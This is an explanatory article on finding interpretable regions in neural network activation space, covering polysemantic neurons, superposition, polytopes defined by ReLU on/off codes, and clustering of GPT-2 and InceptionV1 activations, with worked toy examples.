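# Finding interpretable regions in neural activation space when individual neurons are polysemantic

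## Why one neuron can carry several meanings, and what counts as a region

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent. The single neuron is the obvious unit to start with. Some neurons are monosemantic, which means they have one meaning. For example, one fires for curves at a certain angle, and another for dog heads. Many others are polysemantic, which means they fire for several unrelated things. A high value on a polysemantic neuron doesn't show which of its meanings is present. To find out, an observer also has to look at the other neurons, or at how high the value is, and mark off regions of the space of possible values where only one meaning occurs.

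### Layers, neurons and activation space

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns that result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output is the neuron's activation. The activations of one layer on one input, written as a list, form an activation vector. Activation space is the set of all vectors the layer could have, with one axis per neuron, so each input corresponds to a point in it.

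Activation spaces are large. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) partly uses InceptionV1, an image classifier that was already a standard test case in the field. In convolutional networks like this one, "neuron" usually means a channel, which is a detector that the network applies at every image position. The input to one late layer, inception5a, has 832 channels at each of 49 positions, or 40,768 numbers in total.

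Most language models use a different design, the transformer. It keeps a running vector h, the residual stream, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it twice. First, an attention module adds information from other tokens, giving h′ = h + Attn(h). A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token separately, and the stream becomes h′ + MLP(h′). The MLP computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinearity applied to each neuron separately. The inner vector σ(W₁h′ + b₁) typically has many more entries than the stream.

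The difference between the MLP and the residual stream matters when reading single neurons. The MLP's nonlinearity acts on each axis separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with the axes. The residual stream has no such special axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that rotating the whole stream, and the neighbouring weights to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. It therefore uses "neuron" only for axes like the MLP's. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) follows a common wider usage, in which a neuron is any coordinate of a layer's vector.

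### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Neuron 233 in layer inception5a responds to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe to boats. Black and colleagues show this with the images that activate it most strongly. Their second example, a neuron in the language model GPT-2 Medium, fires strongly for the commas that separate items in a list. Certain prepositions also activate it, as do belittling adjectives such as "lame" and "small".

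Researchers had been reporting cases like these for some years. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) addressed a milder problem. A neuron for the class "grocery store" has to fire both for rows of produce and for a storefront, which look nothing alike, so a single synthetic image that maximises the neuron gives a poor idea of what it detects. Nguyen and colleagues therefore synthesised a separate image for each facet. Those facets belong to one idea, but Black and colleagues found a neuron with unrelated facets in the paper's supplement, the earliest example they could trace in machine learning. A year later, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, showed a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and concluded that neurons may not be the right semantic units. The same article describes earlier work by Wei and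 colleagues, who clustered a network's activations over the training set and visualised the cluster centres. They were already searching for regions, though they did so to show variety within one class.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to the same neuron and argued that it does not detect some subtle property shared by cats and cars. Images optimised to excite the neuron contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. They also described a practical problem with such neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them represents 25 connections, and nobody can examine those individually.

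*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a stricter definition. Under this definition, a neuron is polysemantic if two distinct concepts both drive it to large values and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts. The dog-nose neuron and the comma neuron meet the first condition, but the evidence for them consists only of example inputs, which don't test the second.

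### Superposition and interference

The leading explanation is that networks have more features to represent than they have neurons. Suppose each feature of the input, such as a floppy ear or a mention of a particular person, has its own direction in activation space, given by a weighted combination of neurons. A space with n axes, one per neuron, has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is when a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. Some neurons are then polysemantic because, with more directions than axes, several directions must have a sizeable component along the same axis.

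Elhage and colleagues showed that this happens in very small networks. Their network compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features and two dimensions, the number of features it stores depends on how sparse they are, meaning how often each one is absent. When all five are usually present, the network stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

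In the pentagon, each feature's arrow has length one and lies 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, projecting the activation onto each arrow gives a reading of 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far ones. The other four features are absent, so their nonzero readings are errors caused by the overlap, called interference. The ReLU alone sets the negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours' readings to zero too and leaves the first feature's at 0.69.

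When the first and third features are both present, their arrows add up to a vector that points exactly along the second. After the bias and the ReLU, the second feature reads 0.31 even though it is absent, and the first and third read zero. This does little harm overall because it seldom happens. If each of the five features is absent 90% of the time, two or more are present together on only about 8% of inputs.

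Elhage and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. For a network without the ReLU, the training error behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the arrow of feature i and Iᵢ its importance. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, the second grows as arrows overlap, and the balance never favours storing more features than dimensions. With the ReLU, and one feature fully active at a time, the second sum becomes Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Any overlap too small to get past the bias now costs nothing.

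In a larger network, the same thresholding lets later neurons respond to the right meaning by combining inputs from several polysemantic neurons. Black and colleagues give the example of a neuron A that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and a neuron B that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both fire, a car neuron in the next layer receives positive input from both and crosses its threshold, while a cat neuron receives it only from A and stays inactive. The meaning of A's activation thus depends on B's, which is why we look at regions of their joint space.

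How much of this carries over to large models is less certain. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis, and they cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) list two other ways they can arise. The features may be at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes, or noise during training, such as randomly switching neurons off, may cause the network to spread each feature over several neurons. Methods that look for regions do not depend on which explanation is right.

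### Directions, and the limits of directions

If directions carry the meanings, it makes sense to look for directions instead of neurons, as most interpretability work since about 2020 has done. This work treats an activation as a sum h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, in which each φᵢ is the direction of one feature and αᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Finding these directions is hard. In the experience reported in *Feature Visualization*, random directions sometimes look meaningful, but less often than neurons do.

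The main tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on stored activations from one layer of the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients, z = σ(W_in h + b_in), and its decoder produces a reconstruction ĥ by summing learned directions weighted by those coefficients. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so that only a few directions are active on any one input. The full set of directions, called the dictionary, is several times larger than the number of neurons. Researchers name each direction by reading the inputs that activate it most. Many SAE directions have a much clearer meaning than neurons do, though Barez and colleagues warn that many may be illusory or have no causal effect on what the model does.

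Directions also have problems as units of meaning. Labeling a direction "cougar" applies the label to every activation along it, whatever its length, but lengthening an activation can switch later neurons on or off. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a cougar image, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem. Some concepts have a curved shape in activation space or vary in several ways at once, and a dictionary of separate directions splits such a concept across many entries without linking them.

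As a result, the field now defines its terms more loosely. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a "geometric structure" in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition includes directions and low-dimensional curved surfaces. They regard the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They add that finding one structure that controls a concept does not rule out others elsewhere in the model.

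### Four things that researchers call a region

That definition requires both prediction and causal relevance, and both requirements make sense for a region too. Inputs that fall in the same region should share a meaning, and the network should process them accordingly. The four kinds of region in the literature meet these requirements to quite different degrees, because polytopes and stable regions are defined by what the network does next, while clusters and activation ranges are defined by where inputs fall in activation space.

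**Polytopes.** A polytope is a flat-sided region of a ReLU network's activation space in which every later neuron keeps the same on/off state. The list of these states, written as ones and zeros, is called a spline code. Within a polytope, the rest of the network is exactly one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). Activations that share a map can still differ in meaning, since a network with no nonlinearity has a single polytope that contains every activation. In real networks, the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a single polytope is far too small to be of interest. Black and colleagues therefore propose groups of neighbouring polytopes with similar maps as the unit of meaning. Such a group would count as monosemantic only if its inputs shared a theme and polytope boundaries were denser between themes than within them.

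**Clusters of real activations.** Activations do not fill their space evenly, so one can define a region as a place where many of them cluster. Shafran and colleagues model each cluster as a Gaussian, a cloud with a centre and a few directions along which it mainly varies. Some of their regions are narrow (the word "in" in varying contexts) and some are broad (films, emotions). To judge a region, they sample 25 contexts that it fits well and ask what the contexts have in common. This makes it easy to test whether a region has a single meaning, but leaves open whether the network treats the region as a unit. The clouds describe the data, and later layers might well treat two neighbouring clouds alike or treat parts of one cloud differently. Testing this requires an intervention, such as moving an activation towards a cluster's centre and watching the output. Shafran and colleagues also find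 that a broad concept often takes several adjacent Gaussians to cover.

**Ranges of one neuron's values.** Haider and colleagues assign ranges of a single neuron's values to different concepts. They collect the neuron's values on all inputs labelled with a concept, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assign the interval from μ − τσ to μ + τσ to that concept, where τ adjusts the width. In activation space this is a slab, bounded along one axis and unlimited along all the others. The interval will contain most of its own concept's values more or less by construction, so the test is whether other concepts' values fall outside it. If they do, changing the neuron only when its value is inside the interval should affect that concept without affecting the others. They also use "polysemantic" more loosely, for any neuron that ranks high for more than one class in a dataset. In GPT-2,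 the top 30% of neurons for the two classes of IMDB film reviews overlap by more than 60%, but those classes, positive and negative reviews, are related concepts.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) defines **stable regions** as parts of activation space where a transformer's output barely changes as its residual stream shifts. At their boundaries, the output changes sharply over a short distance. These regions appear to be much larger than polytopes. A path between the activations of two dissimilar prompts typically crosses one sharp boundary, while hundreds or thousands of neurons switch sign. The definition includes causal relevance but leaves open whether inputs with the same meaning share a region and inputs with different meanings do not. Even sharply bounded regions could fail this test, because the experiments measure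 what the model computes just before it predicts the next token, and two prompts on unrelated subjects may call for the same next word.

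## How ReLU layers divide activation space into polytopes

The weights and biases of a ReLU network completely determine its polytopes, so one can work out the polytopes of a small network by hand without running any inputs through it.

### One neuron makes one cut

A ReLU neuron that reads an activation x from the previous layer computes ReLU(w·x + b), where w is its weight vector and b is its bias. The neuron is on where w·x + b is positive and off everywhere else. The points where w·x + b equals zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The weights set the hyperplane's orientation, and the bias shifts it. When the neuron is off, it outputs zero, as if its row had been deleted from the weight matrix.

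Each of the layer's N neurons cuts the space in two. Each resulting piece is an intersection of N half-spaces, one per neuron, so it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Some pieces extend to infinity. The same neurons are on everywhere in a piece, so the layer's affine map there is its usual weights and biases with the rows for the "off" neurons set to zero.

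Suppose a layer has two neurons whose values can be negative, as in a residual stream, and neuron 1 is the one that responds to both cat ears and car wheels. A cat ear puts the activation at (0.8, 0.6), and a car wheel puts it at (0.8, −0.6). Neuron 1 has the same value for either, so its value doesn't distinguish them. Neuron 2's value does, but it is zero whether both are present or neither is.

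The next layer has a cat unit with weights (0.8, 0.6) and a car unit with weights (0.8, −0.6), each with bias −0.5. At full strength, a feature contributes 1 to its own unit and 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28 to the other. The bias is large enough to cancel this 0.28 of interference.

| What is present | Activation | Cat unit before ReLU | Car unit before ReLU | On/off code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0,0) |
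| Cat ear | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.5 | −0.22 | (1,0) |
| Car wheel | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.22 | 0.5 | (0,1) |
| Both | (1.6, 0) | 0.78 | 0.78 | (1,1) |
| Car wheel, double strength | (1.6, −1.2) | 0.06 | 1.5 | (1,1) |

The two boundary lines cross at (0.625, 0) and divide the plane into four wedges. In the (0,1) wedge the layer's output is (0, 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.5). In the (1,1) wedge it is (0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.5, 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.5).

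In the last row of the table, an activation grows longer without changing direction. A wheel at strength s gives the car unit s − 0.5 and the cat unit 0.28s − 0.5. The car unit is on only above s = 0.5, so a fainter wheel has the same code as an empty picture. Above s = 0.5/0.28 ≈ 1.79, the cat unit also turns on, although there is no cat. The direction therefore means "car wheel" only between those two strengths. Black and colleagues argued that feature directions need a range of validity like this one, and proposed that polytope boundaries mark its limits. Their measurements in InceptionV1 supported this only for the lower limit.

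### Later layers bend the boundaries

A third unit, in the next layer, sums the outputs of the cat and car units and has a bias of −0.4. It turns on when there is enough evidence of either object. In the (1,0) wedge, only the cat unit is active, so the third unit's boundary is the line 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ = 0.9. In the (0,1) wedge, the boundary is 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ = 0.9. In the (1,1) wedge, both units contribute, the x₂ terms cancel, and the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0.875. These three segments form a continuous line that bends at (0.875, 0.33), where it crosses the car unit's boundary, and at (0.875, −0.33), where it crosses the cat unit's boundary.

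In larger networks, too, a neuron's boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. Inside any one polytope of the earlier layers, the later neuron's input is an affine function of x, so its boundary there is flat. A flat boundary that crosses a convex polytope splits it into two convex polytopes, so the polytopes stay convex however many layers follow.

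A bent boundary can close on itself. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) illustrates a network whose three first-layer neurons cut the plane into seven regions. The boundary of one second-layer neuron forms a ring of six segments around the middle region and splits each of the six surrounding regions in two, for a total of 13.

### Spline codes name regions and pathways

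A spline code identifies one of these polytopes. Black and colleagues compute the code over layers L to L+K, with one digit for each of the M neurons in those layers. Each code corresponds to one polytope in the input space of layer L. The code depends on the choice of layers, since including more of them divides the same space more finely.

A spline code also labels a pathway through the network. For three weight matrices, the matrix of the affine map is

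A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices containing the code's ones and zeros. Each entry of A is a sum over all chains of neurons that lead from one input to one output, and each chain contributes the product of its weights. The zeros delete every chain that passes through an "off" neuron. What remains is a linear subnetwork.

In the cat-and-car example, the full code has three digits. In the polytope with code (0,1,1), the third unit outputs 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.9, so raising neuron 2 lowers its output. In the polytope with code (1,1,1), the third unit outputs 1.6x₁ − 1.4, so neuron 2 has no effect on it.

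Polytopes with different codes can also have the same map. If the third unit is the network's only output, the network outputs zero throughout all four polytopes whose codes end in 0. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for typical weights, most polytopes have a map of their own.

The Hamming distance between two spline codes is the number of positions at which they differ. The codes of two polytopes that share a face differ at exactly one position, and Gaines and Bi prove that a polytope in a d-dimensional space has at most 2d such neighbours on average, whatever the network's width or depth. Computing the Hamming distance between two activations' codes takes only two runs of the network and a comparison, but the result can undercount the boundaries between the activations. In the example, the straight line from (0, 2) to (0, −2) passes through the codes (1,0,1), (1,0,0), (0,0,0), (0,1,0) and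 (0,1,1). The line crosses four boundaries, but the codes at its two ends differ at only two positions because the third unit switches off and then on again.

Gaines and Bi prefer to count the minimum number of boundaries that a path between the two polytopes must cross. This requires mapping which polytopes are adjacent, which is practical only for tiny networks. For a network with 128 neurons that takes a ten-dimensional activation as input, they stopped the search after eight million polytopes.

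### How many polytopes there are

M neurons have 2ᴹ possible on/off codes, but many of these codes belong to no point in the space. The three units in the example have eight codes and only seven polytopes. The code (0,0,1) is empty, since the third unit can't turn on when both of its inputs are zero. For m hyperplanes in general position in n dimensions, the exact count is

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n)

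where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of m. When m is much larger than n, this is close to mⁿ/n!, which is far below 2ᵐ.

In some networks, depth brings back the exponential count because each layer splits every piece that the earlier layers made. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) discusses a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth that a network can compute with only 3n + 4 neurons. However, adding a little random noise to the weights removes most of the teeth. To create that many pieces, a neuron's input has to cross the same threshold many times, which requires either very steep weights or very well-coordinated ones.

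For typical random weights, Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of polytopes per unit of volume is at most (TN)ⁿ/n!, where N is the number of neurons in the whole network, provided N is at least n. T is a constant that depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases. Training does not seem to change the number of polytopes much. They trained a network of 96 neurons to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task that is easier with many polytopes. The network started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 polytopes and never exceeded a small multiple of that.

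The exact counts by Gaines and Bi agree well with this. Their trained networks with four layers of 16 neurons and a four-dimensional input had about 624,000 polytopes on average. The formula for a single layer of 64 neurons gives 679,121, while the number of on/off combinations of 64 neurons is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

The number of polytopes can still be very large, because the dimension of the space is in the exponent, and for inception5a that dimension is 40,768. Even a small language model has more polytopes than anyone could inspect. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports the codes of 220,738 samples in a two-layer transformer with ReLU MLPs. The samples fell into 67,313 different polytopes in the first MLP and 145,834 in the second, an average of about 3 and 1.5 samples per polytope, respectively.

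### Smooth activations and soft codes

ReLU is one member of a family of functions that choose between affine pieces. The general form, called a max-affine spline, is

z(x) = maxᵣ (aᵣ·x + bᵣ), for r = 1, …, R

Each aᵣ·x + bᵣ is an affine function defined on the whole space, and the output at x is the largest of their values. These functions also determine the regions, since region r is the set of points where piece r is largest. ReLU is the case R = 2, with pieces (a₁, b₁) = (0, 0) and (a₂, b₂) = (w, b). Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values in an image patch, is another case, with one piece for each value. *Mad Max* (2018) explains that intersecting the half-spaces of all the ReLUs in a layer gives the partition of the layer's input space.

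*From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) connects this choice between pieces to clustering. If b = −½‖w‖², a ReLU is on for exactly the points closer to w than to the origin. The cat unit meets this condition because its weight vector has length 1 and its bias is −0.5, so it is on wherever the activation is closer to the cat ear at (0.8, 0.6) than to (0, 0). If w and the origin are each the centre of a Gaussian cloud, the ReLU assigns each point to the more probable cloud, however close the two probabilities are.

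A soft version weights each piece by its probability instead. If the neuron's input is u = w·x + b, the probability of "on" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and the output is u times that probability. This is a known activation function called the sigmoid gated linear unit. Balestriero and Baraniuk also recover swish, another popular activation function, by adding a parameter that sharpens or flattens the probability.

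GELU, the activation in GPT-2, has the same form. It outputs u·Φ(u), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u, so Φ(u) can serve as the neuron's soft code. With GELU in place of ReLU, the car wheel's code changes from (0, 1) to about (0.41, 0.69), and the cat unit outputs −0.09 instead of zero. This reduces the interference but does not remove it. When u is at least 3 or at most −3, the code is within 0.002 of one or zero, and polytopes with hard boundaries are a good approximation. Closer to the threshold, the affine map is a blend of the maps from neighboring polytopes, in proportions that change from point to point, so the boundary becomes a gradual transition.

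Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, keep the boundaries flat by replacing each smooth activation with a small ReLU network that approximates it closely on a given dataset. The resulting polytopes are exact for the approximation, which is guaranteed to be close to the original only on that dataset. They do the same for SwiGLU, which many newer language models use. SwiGLU multiplies a swish by a second weighted sum of the input, so even with a hard on/off gate it would be quadratic within each region, whereas a ReLU network is affine.

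### Why attention does not fit

Attention is harder to describe with polytopes. An attention head weights tokens by a softmax, which exponentiates a set of scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The scores come from products of activations at different positions, and the head then multiplies the weights by activations again. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) points out that softmax is smooth and not piecewise linear, so the usual counts of regions do not apply. One token's effect also depends on the others, so a region in a single token's activation space can move when the rest of the prompt changes. Black and colleagues left open how to extend polytopes to attention.

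When a prompt has only one token, attention reduces to a fixed matrix multiplication, because a softmax over a single score always gives a weight of 1. Ma and Wolfinger use this to show that a transformer with piecewise-linear MLPs divides its activation spaces into affine regions for such prompts. For longer prompts, they keep that partition and treat the other tokens as moving the activation from one region to another. This description is convenient, but the polytopes don't help determine how far the activation moves or where it ends up.

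Transformers also normalise the stream before each block by dividing it by a measure of its length. This operation isn't affine either, and it weakens the argument from scaling. After normalisation, a block receives nearly the same input whether the whole stream has strength 1 or 2, so the false cat at s = 1.79 might never appear. Changing one feature's strength relative to the rest would still change the block's input.

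### Do neighbouring polytopes have similar meanings?

The geometry helps with polysemantic neurons only if it is related to meaning, and Black and colleagues argue that it is. Neighbouring polytopes differ only in whether one neuron is active, so the network should transform activations in them in nearly the same way, and activations that it transforms in the same way probably have similar meanings.

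Inputs x and y that share a code lie in the same polytope and go through exactly the same affine map. Their outputs differ by A(x − y), where A is the map's matrix, so a given step within the polytope has the same effect wherever it starts. Inputs in the same polytope can still differ in meaning. A cat ear together with a wheel has the code (1,1), and so does a wheel at double strength, but the cat and car units output (0.78, 0.78) for the pair and (0.06, 1.5) for the strong wheel.

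Turning a neuron on by crossing its boundary adds the matrix caᵀ to A, where a is the vector of weights through which the neuron's input depends on x, and c is the vector of effects that its output has on the network's output. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) proves that flipping a single neuron always causes this kind of change, called a rank-one update, even deep inside a network. Black and colleagues suggest measuring the difference between two maps by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. By that measure, the flip changes the map by ‖c‖·‖a‖.

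The change is small when the neuron is one of thousands with comparable weights, and Black and colleagues' argument requires that no neuron has unusually large weights. The example has only two units, and turning on the cat unit adds a matrix of norm 1 to a map of norm 1. A large outgoing weight has a similar effect in a bigger network. If the cat unit fed into a later neuron with a weight of 25, the false 0.06 from the strong wheel would become 1.5, as much as the car unit's own output. But the output never jumps at the boundary, because a ReLU neuron starts from zero when it turns on and its effect grows gradually as the activation moves past the boundary.

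Flips also differ in importance. According to *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018), the largest changes come from neurons in the network's narrowest layer. Hamming distance does not reflect these differences because it counts every neuron equally.

Most pairs of real activations are many boundaries apart. In networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Hanin and Rolnick found that a typical input lies about 1/N from the nearest boundary, where N is again the number of neurons, and that a line through the input space crosses roughly N boundaries. If k flips each change the map by a small amount ε, the total change could be as large as kε, closer to √k·ε if the changes point in unrelated directions, or zero if they cancel. For example, if two neurons compute ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) and the second is subtracted from the first, the result is u on both sides of their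 shared boundary, so the map stays the same even though both neurons flip. This is why Black and colleagues say only that Hamming distance corresponds to the *expected* difference between maps.

There is some evidence that this kind of cancellation is common, or that many flips are too weak to matter. According to *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022), several neighbouring regions may have nearly the same map in networks with more parameters than they need, so the density of regions is a poor measure of how nonlinear a network is. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), most of the MNIST networks tested kept much of their accuracy when their maps were replaced by ten representative ones, or even a single one. This supports grouping polytopes by their maps, but it casts doubt on the idea that such groups correspond to meanings, because when a single map handles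 all ten digits, knowing which map applies doesn't reveal which digit is present.

Inferring meanings from maps has another weakness. Black and colleagues reason that a network can treat two similar inputs alike by placing them in nearby polytopes. But they also describe how two pictures of cats might start far apart, in polytopes with quite different maps, and still reach the same place a few layers later. Inputs with distant codes can therefore share a meaning, and whether inputs with nearby codes usually do depends on where a trained network puts real inputs. Black and colleagues investigated this by clustering the codes of images and text.

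## Finding regions by clustering activations or on/off patterns

Black and colleagues looked for regions of activation space that each had a single meaning, whereas most attempts to understand a polysemantic neuron start with the neuron and try to separate its meanings. They expected each meaning of a polysemantic neuron to belong to a different region. To find these regions, they collected activations, chose a distance measure, ran a clustering algorithm, and read the inputs in each cluster.

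### Collecting activations and measuring distances

For text, they ran GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, on a random sample from the Pile, a large dataset of web pages, scientific papers, code and other documents. Sharkey, one of the two lead authors, explained in an online discussion of the paper that they took six evenly spaced tokens from each sequence of 1,024, skipping the first 100. Each token became one point with 3,072 coordinates, one for each neuron in the chosen layer's MLP. For images, they used InceptionV1 and took the values of all the channels at one fixed position, so each image also became one point.

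They clustered these points both by the Euclidean distance between activations and by the Hamming distance between the activations' spline codes, which they computed from the chosen layer to the end of the network. For the last three layers of GPT-2 Small, each code has 9,216 digits. Such a code would identify an exact polytope in a ReLU network, but it doesn't in GPT-2, which uses GELU and has attention between its MLPs.

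### How HDBSCAN forms clusters

They used HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups of points with emptier space between them. It extends DBSCAN, which applies one distance threshold to the whole dataset. HDBSCAN instead builds a hierarchy for all possible thresholds, as *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) explains, so it can find tight and loose clusters in the same data. The user doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.

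The algorithm first estimates how crowded each point's surroundings are. A point's core distance is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, for some k that the user picks. The documentation of hdbscan, a software library that implements the algorithm, then defines the mutual reachability distance between points a and b as

max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}

where d(a, b) is the original distance. This hardly affects points in crowded areas, but it moves isolated points away from everything else, so a single stray point can't join two clusters together.

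HDBSCAN then links the points and gradually lowers a limit on the length of the links. As the longer links disappear, the data falls apart into smaller groups. If a break separates fewer points than a minimum cluster size, the algorithm treats them as having dropped out of a cluster that otherwise continues. If both sides are large enough, they become two new clusters. To choose between a cluster and the smaller ones inside it, HDBSCAN computes each cluster's stability,

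Σₚ (λₚ − λ_birth)

where λ is one divided by the current limit, λ_birth is its value when the cluster appears, and λₚ is its value when point p leaves. Large clusters that survive over a wide range of limits have high stability. HDBSCAN keeps a cluster if it is more stable than the clusters inside it combined.

Suppose seven points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 20, with k = 2 and a minimum cluster size of three. The point at 20 has a core distance of 9, so it drops out when the distance limit falls below 9. Below 8, the other six points split into two groups of three, and below 2 these groups dissolve. Each group has a stability of 3 × (1/2 − 1/8) = 1.125. Their total of 2.25 exceeds the stability of the cluster of all seven points, about 0.86, so HDBSCAN returns the two groups and labels the point at 20 as noise.

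Black and colleagues write that most of the clusters they found were monosemantic. This doesn't show that most activations fall in monosemantic clusters, and they don't report how many activations HDBSCAN left unclustered. An activation with an unusual combination of features has few close neighbours, so HDBSCAN would tend to label it as noise.

### What the clusters contained

In layer 4c of InceptionV1, Black and colleagues found clusters for specific kinds of animals. The clusters they display are a random selection from those with enough images. In the later layers of GPT-2 Small, clusters of activations included DNA strings and specific emotional states. Clustering the codes gave similar results. One cluster from an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one from a later layer grouped different terms for the patients in medical trials. The paper's appendix shows eight more clusters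 from GPT-2 Small, seven of which have fairly definite labels:

| Clustered by | Layers (numbered 0 to 11) | What the tokens have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | The word "is" and its contraction |
| Activation | 4 | Dates |
| Activation | 4 | Forward slashes in file paths |
| Activation | 11 | Multiples of ten, in words or digits |
| Spline code | 7–11 | Spans of time |
| Spline code | 8–11 | Decimal points in numbers |
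| Spline code | 9–11 | References to figures and tables |

For the eighth, Black and colleagues suggest words followed by commas, and add "or conjunctive pronouns?" in brackets.

The codes work even though they discard the size of every activation. Black and colleagues explain that each digit shows which side of a boundary the activation lies on, and thousands of such constraints confine it to a small region. In the cat-and-car network from the previous section, for example, the code of a car wheel changes twice as the wheel gets stronger, so it roughly indicates strength.

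This depends on the biases. Without them, a wheel would have the code (1,1) at every strength. Sharkey similarly noted in the discussion that if every boundary passed through the origin, polytopes would essentially be directions.

Whether a threshold is meaningful also depends on the model. *CSP-Atlas* (2026) studies on/off patterns in a transformer that OpenAI designed to be sparse, where most MLP outputs are exactly zero on any given input. It argues that thresholding these outputs reflects real structure, whereas a threshold in ordinary GELU or SwiGLU models would cut arbitrarily through a dense range of values. This criticism applies only partly to the GPT-2 codes, because GELU behaves almost like ReLU except when its input is near zero. Those inputs still get a definite digit that the network's behaviour doesn't justify.

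### Directions turned out to be monosemantic too

Black and colleagues also tested whether directions work as well as regions. They used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a matrix of activations A (one column per token) as a product ZY, where neither Z nor Y has negative entries. Each column of Z is a direction, and the entries of Y are the amounts of each direction in each activation. Because the entries can't be negative, the directions can't cancel each other out, so they tend to correspond to parts that add up to the whole.

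They ran NMF on activations from layer 4 of GPT-2 Small to get 64 directions, and separately clustered the spline codes of the same activations. For each direction, they computed its cosine similarity with every activation (how closely the two point the same way) and checked which clusters the most similar activations came from. If directions changed meaning from one polytope to another, these activations should have come from unrelated clusters. Instead, most directions looked monosemantic, and the same procedure also found monosemantic directions in InceptionV1.

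Black and colleagues concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer, even though the individual neurons are highly polysemantic. This weakens the case for regions, since a strong version of the polytope view would predict that even the best directions change meaning as they cross boundaries. If the conclusion is right, a researcher could identify those meanings without dividing the space.

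The test was easy for directions to pass, though. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can't show whether a direction's meaning changes with its strength. The plots also include only the activations most closely aligned with each direction, which fill a narrow cone that is itself a region. A direction must also keep its meaning in activations that only partly align with it to be useful when several features are present.

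Later work gave further support for directions found by factorisation. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to MLP activations in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. This variant allows negative entries in Z, which suits activation functions that can output negative numbers. They had a language model describe each direction from the text that activated it most, then write five new sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the directions responded more strongly to the matching sentences than to the neutral ones.

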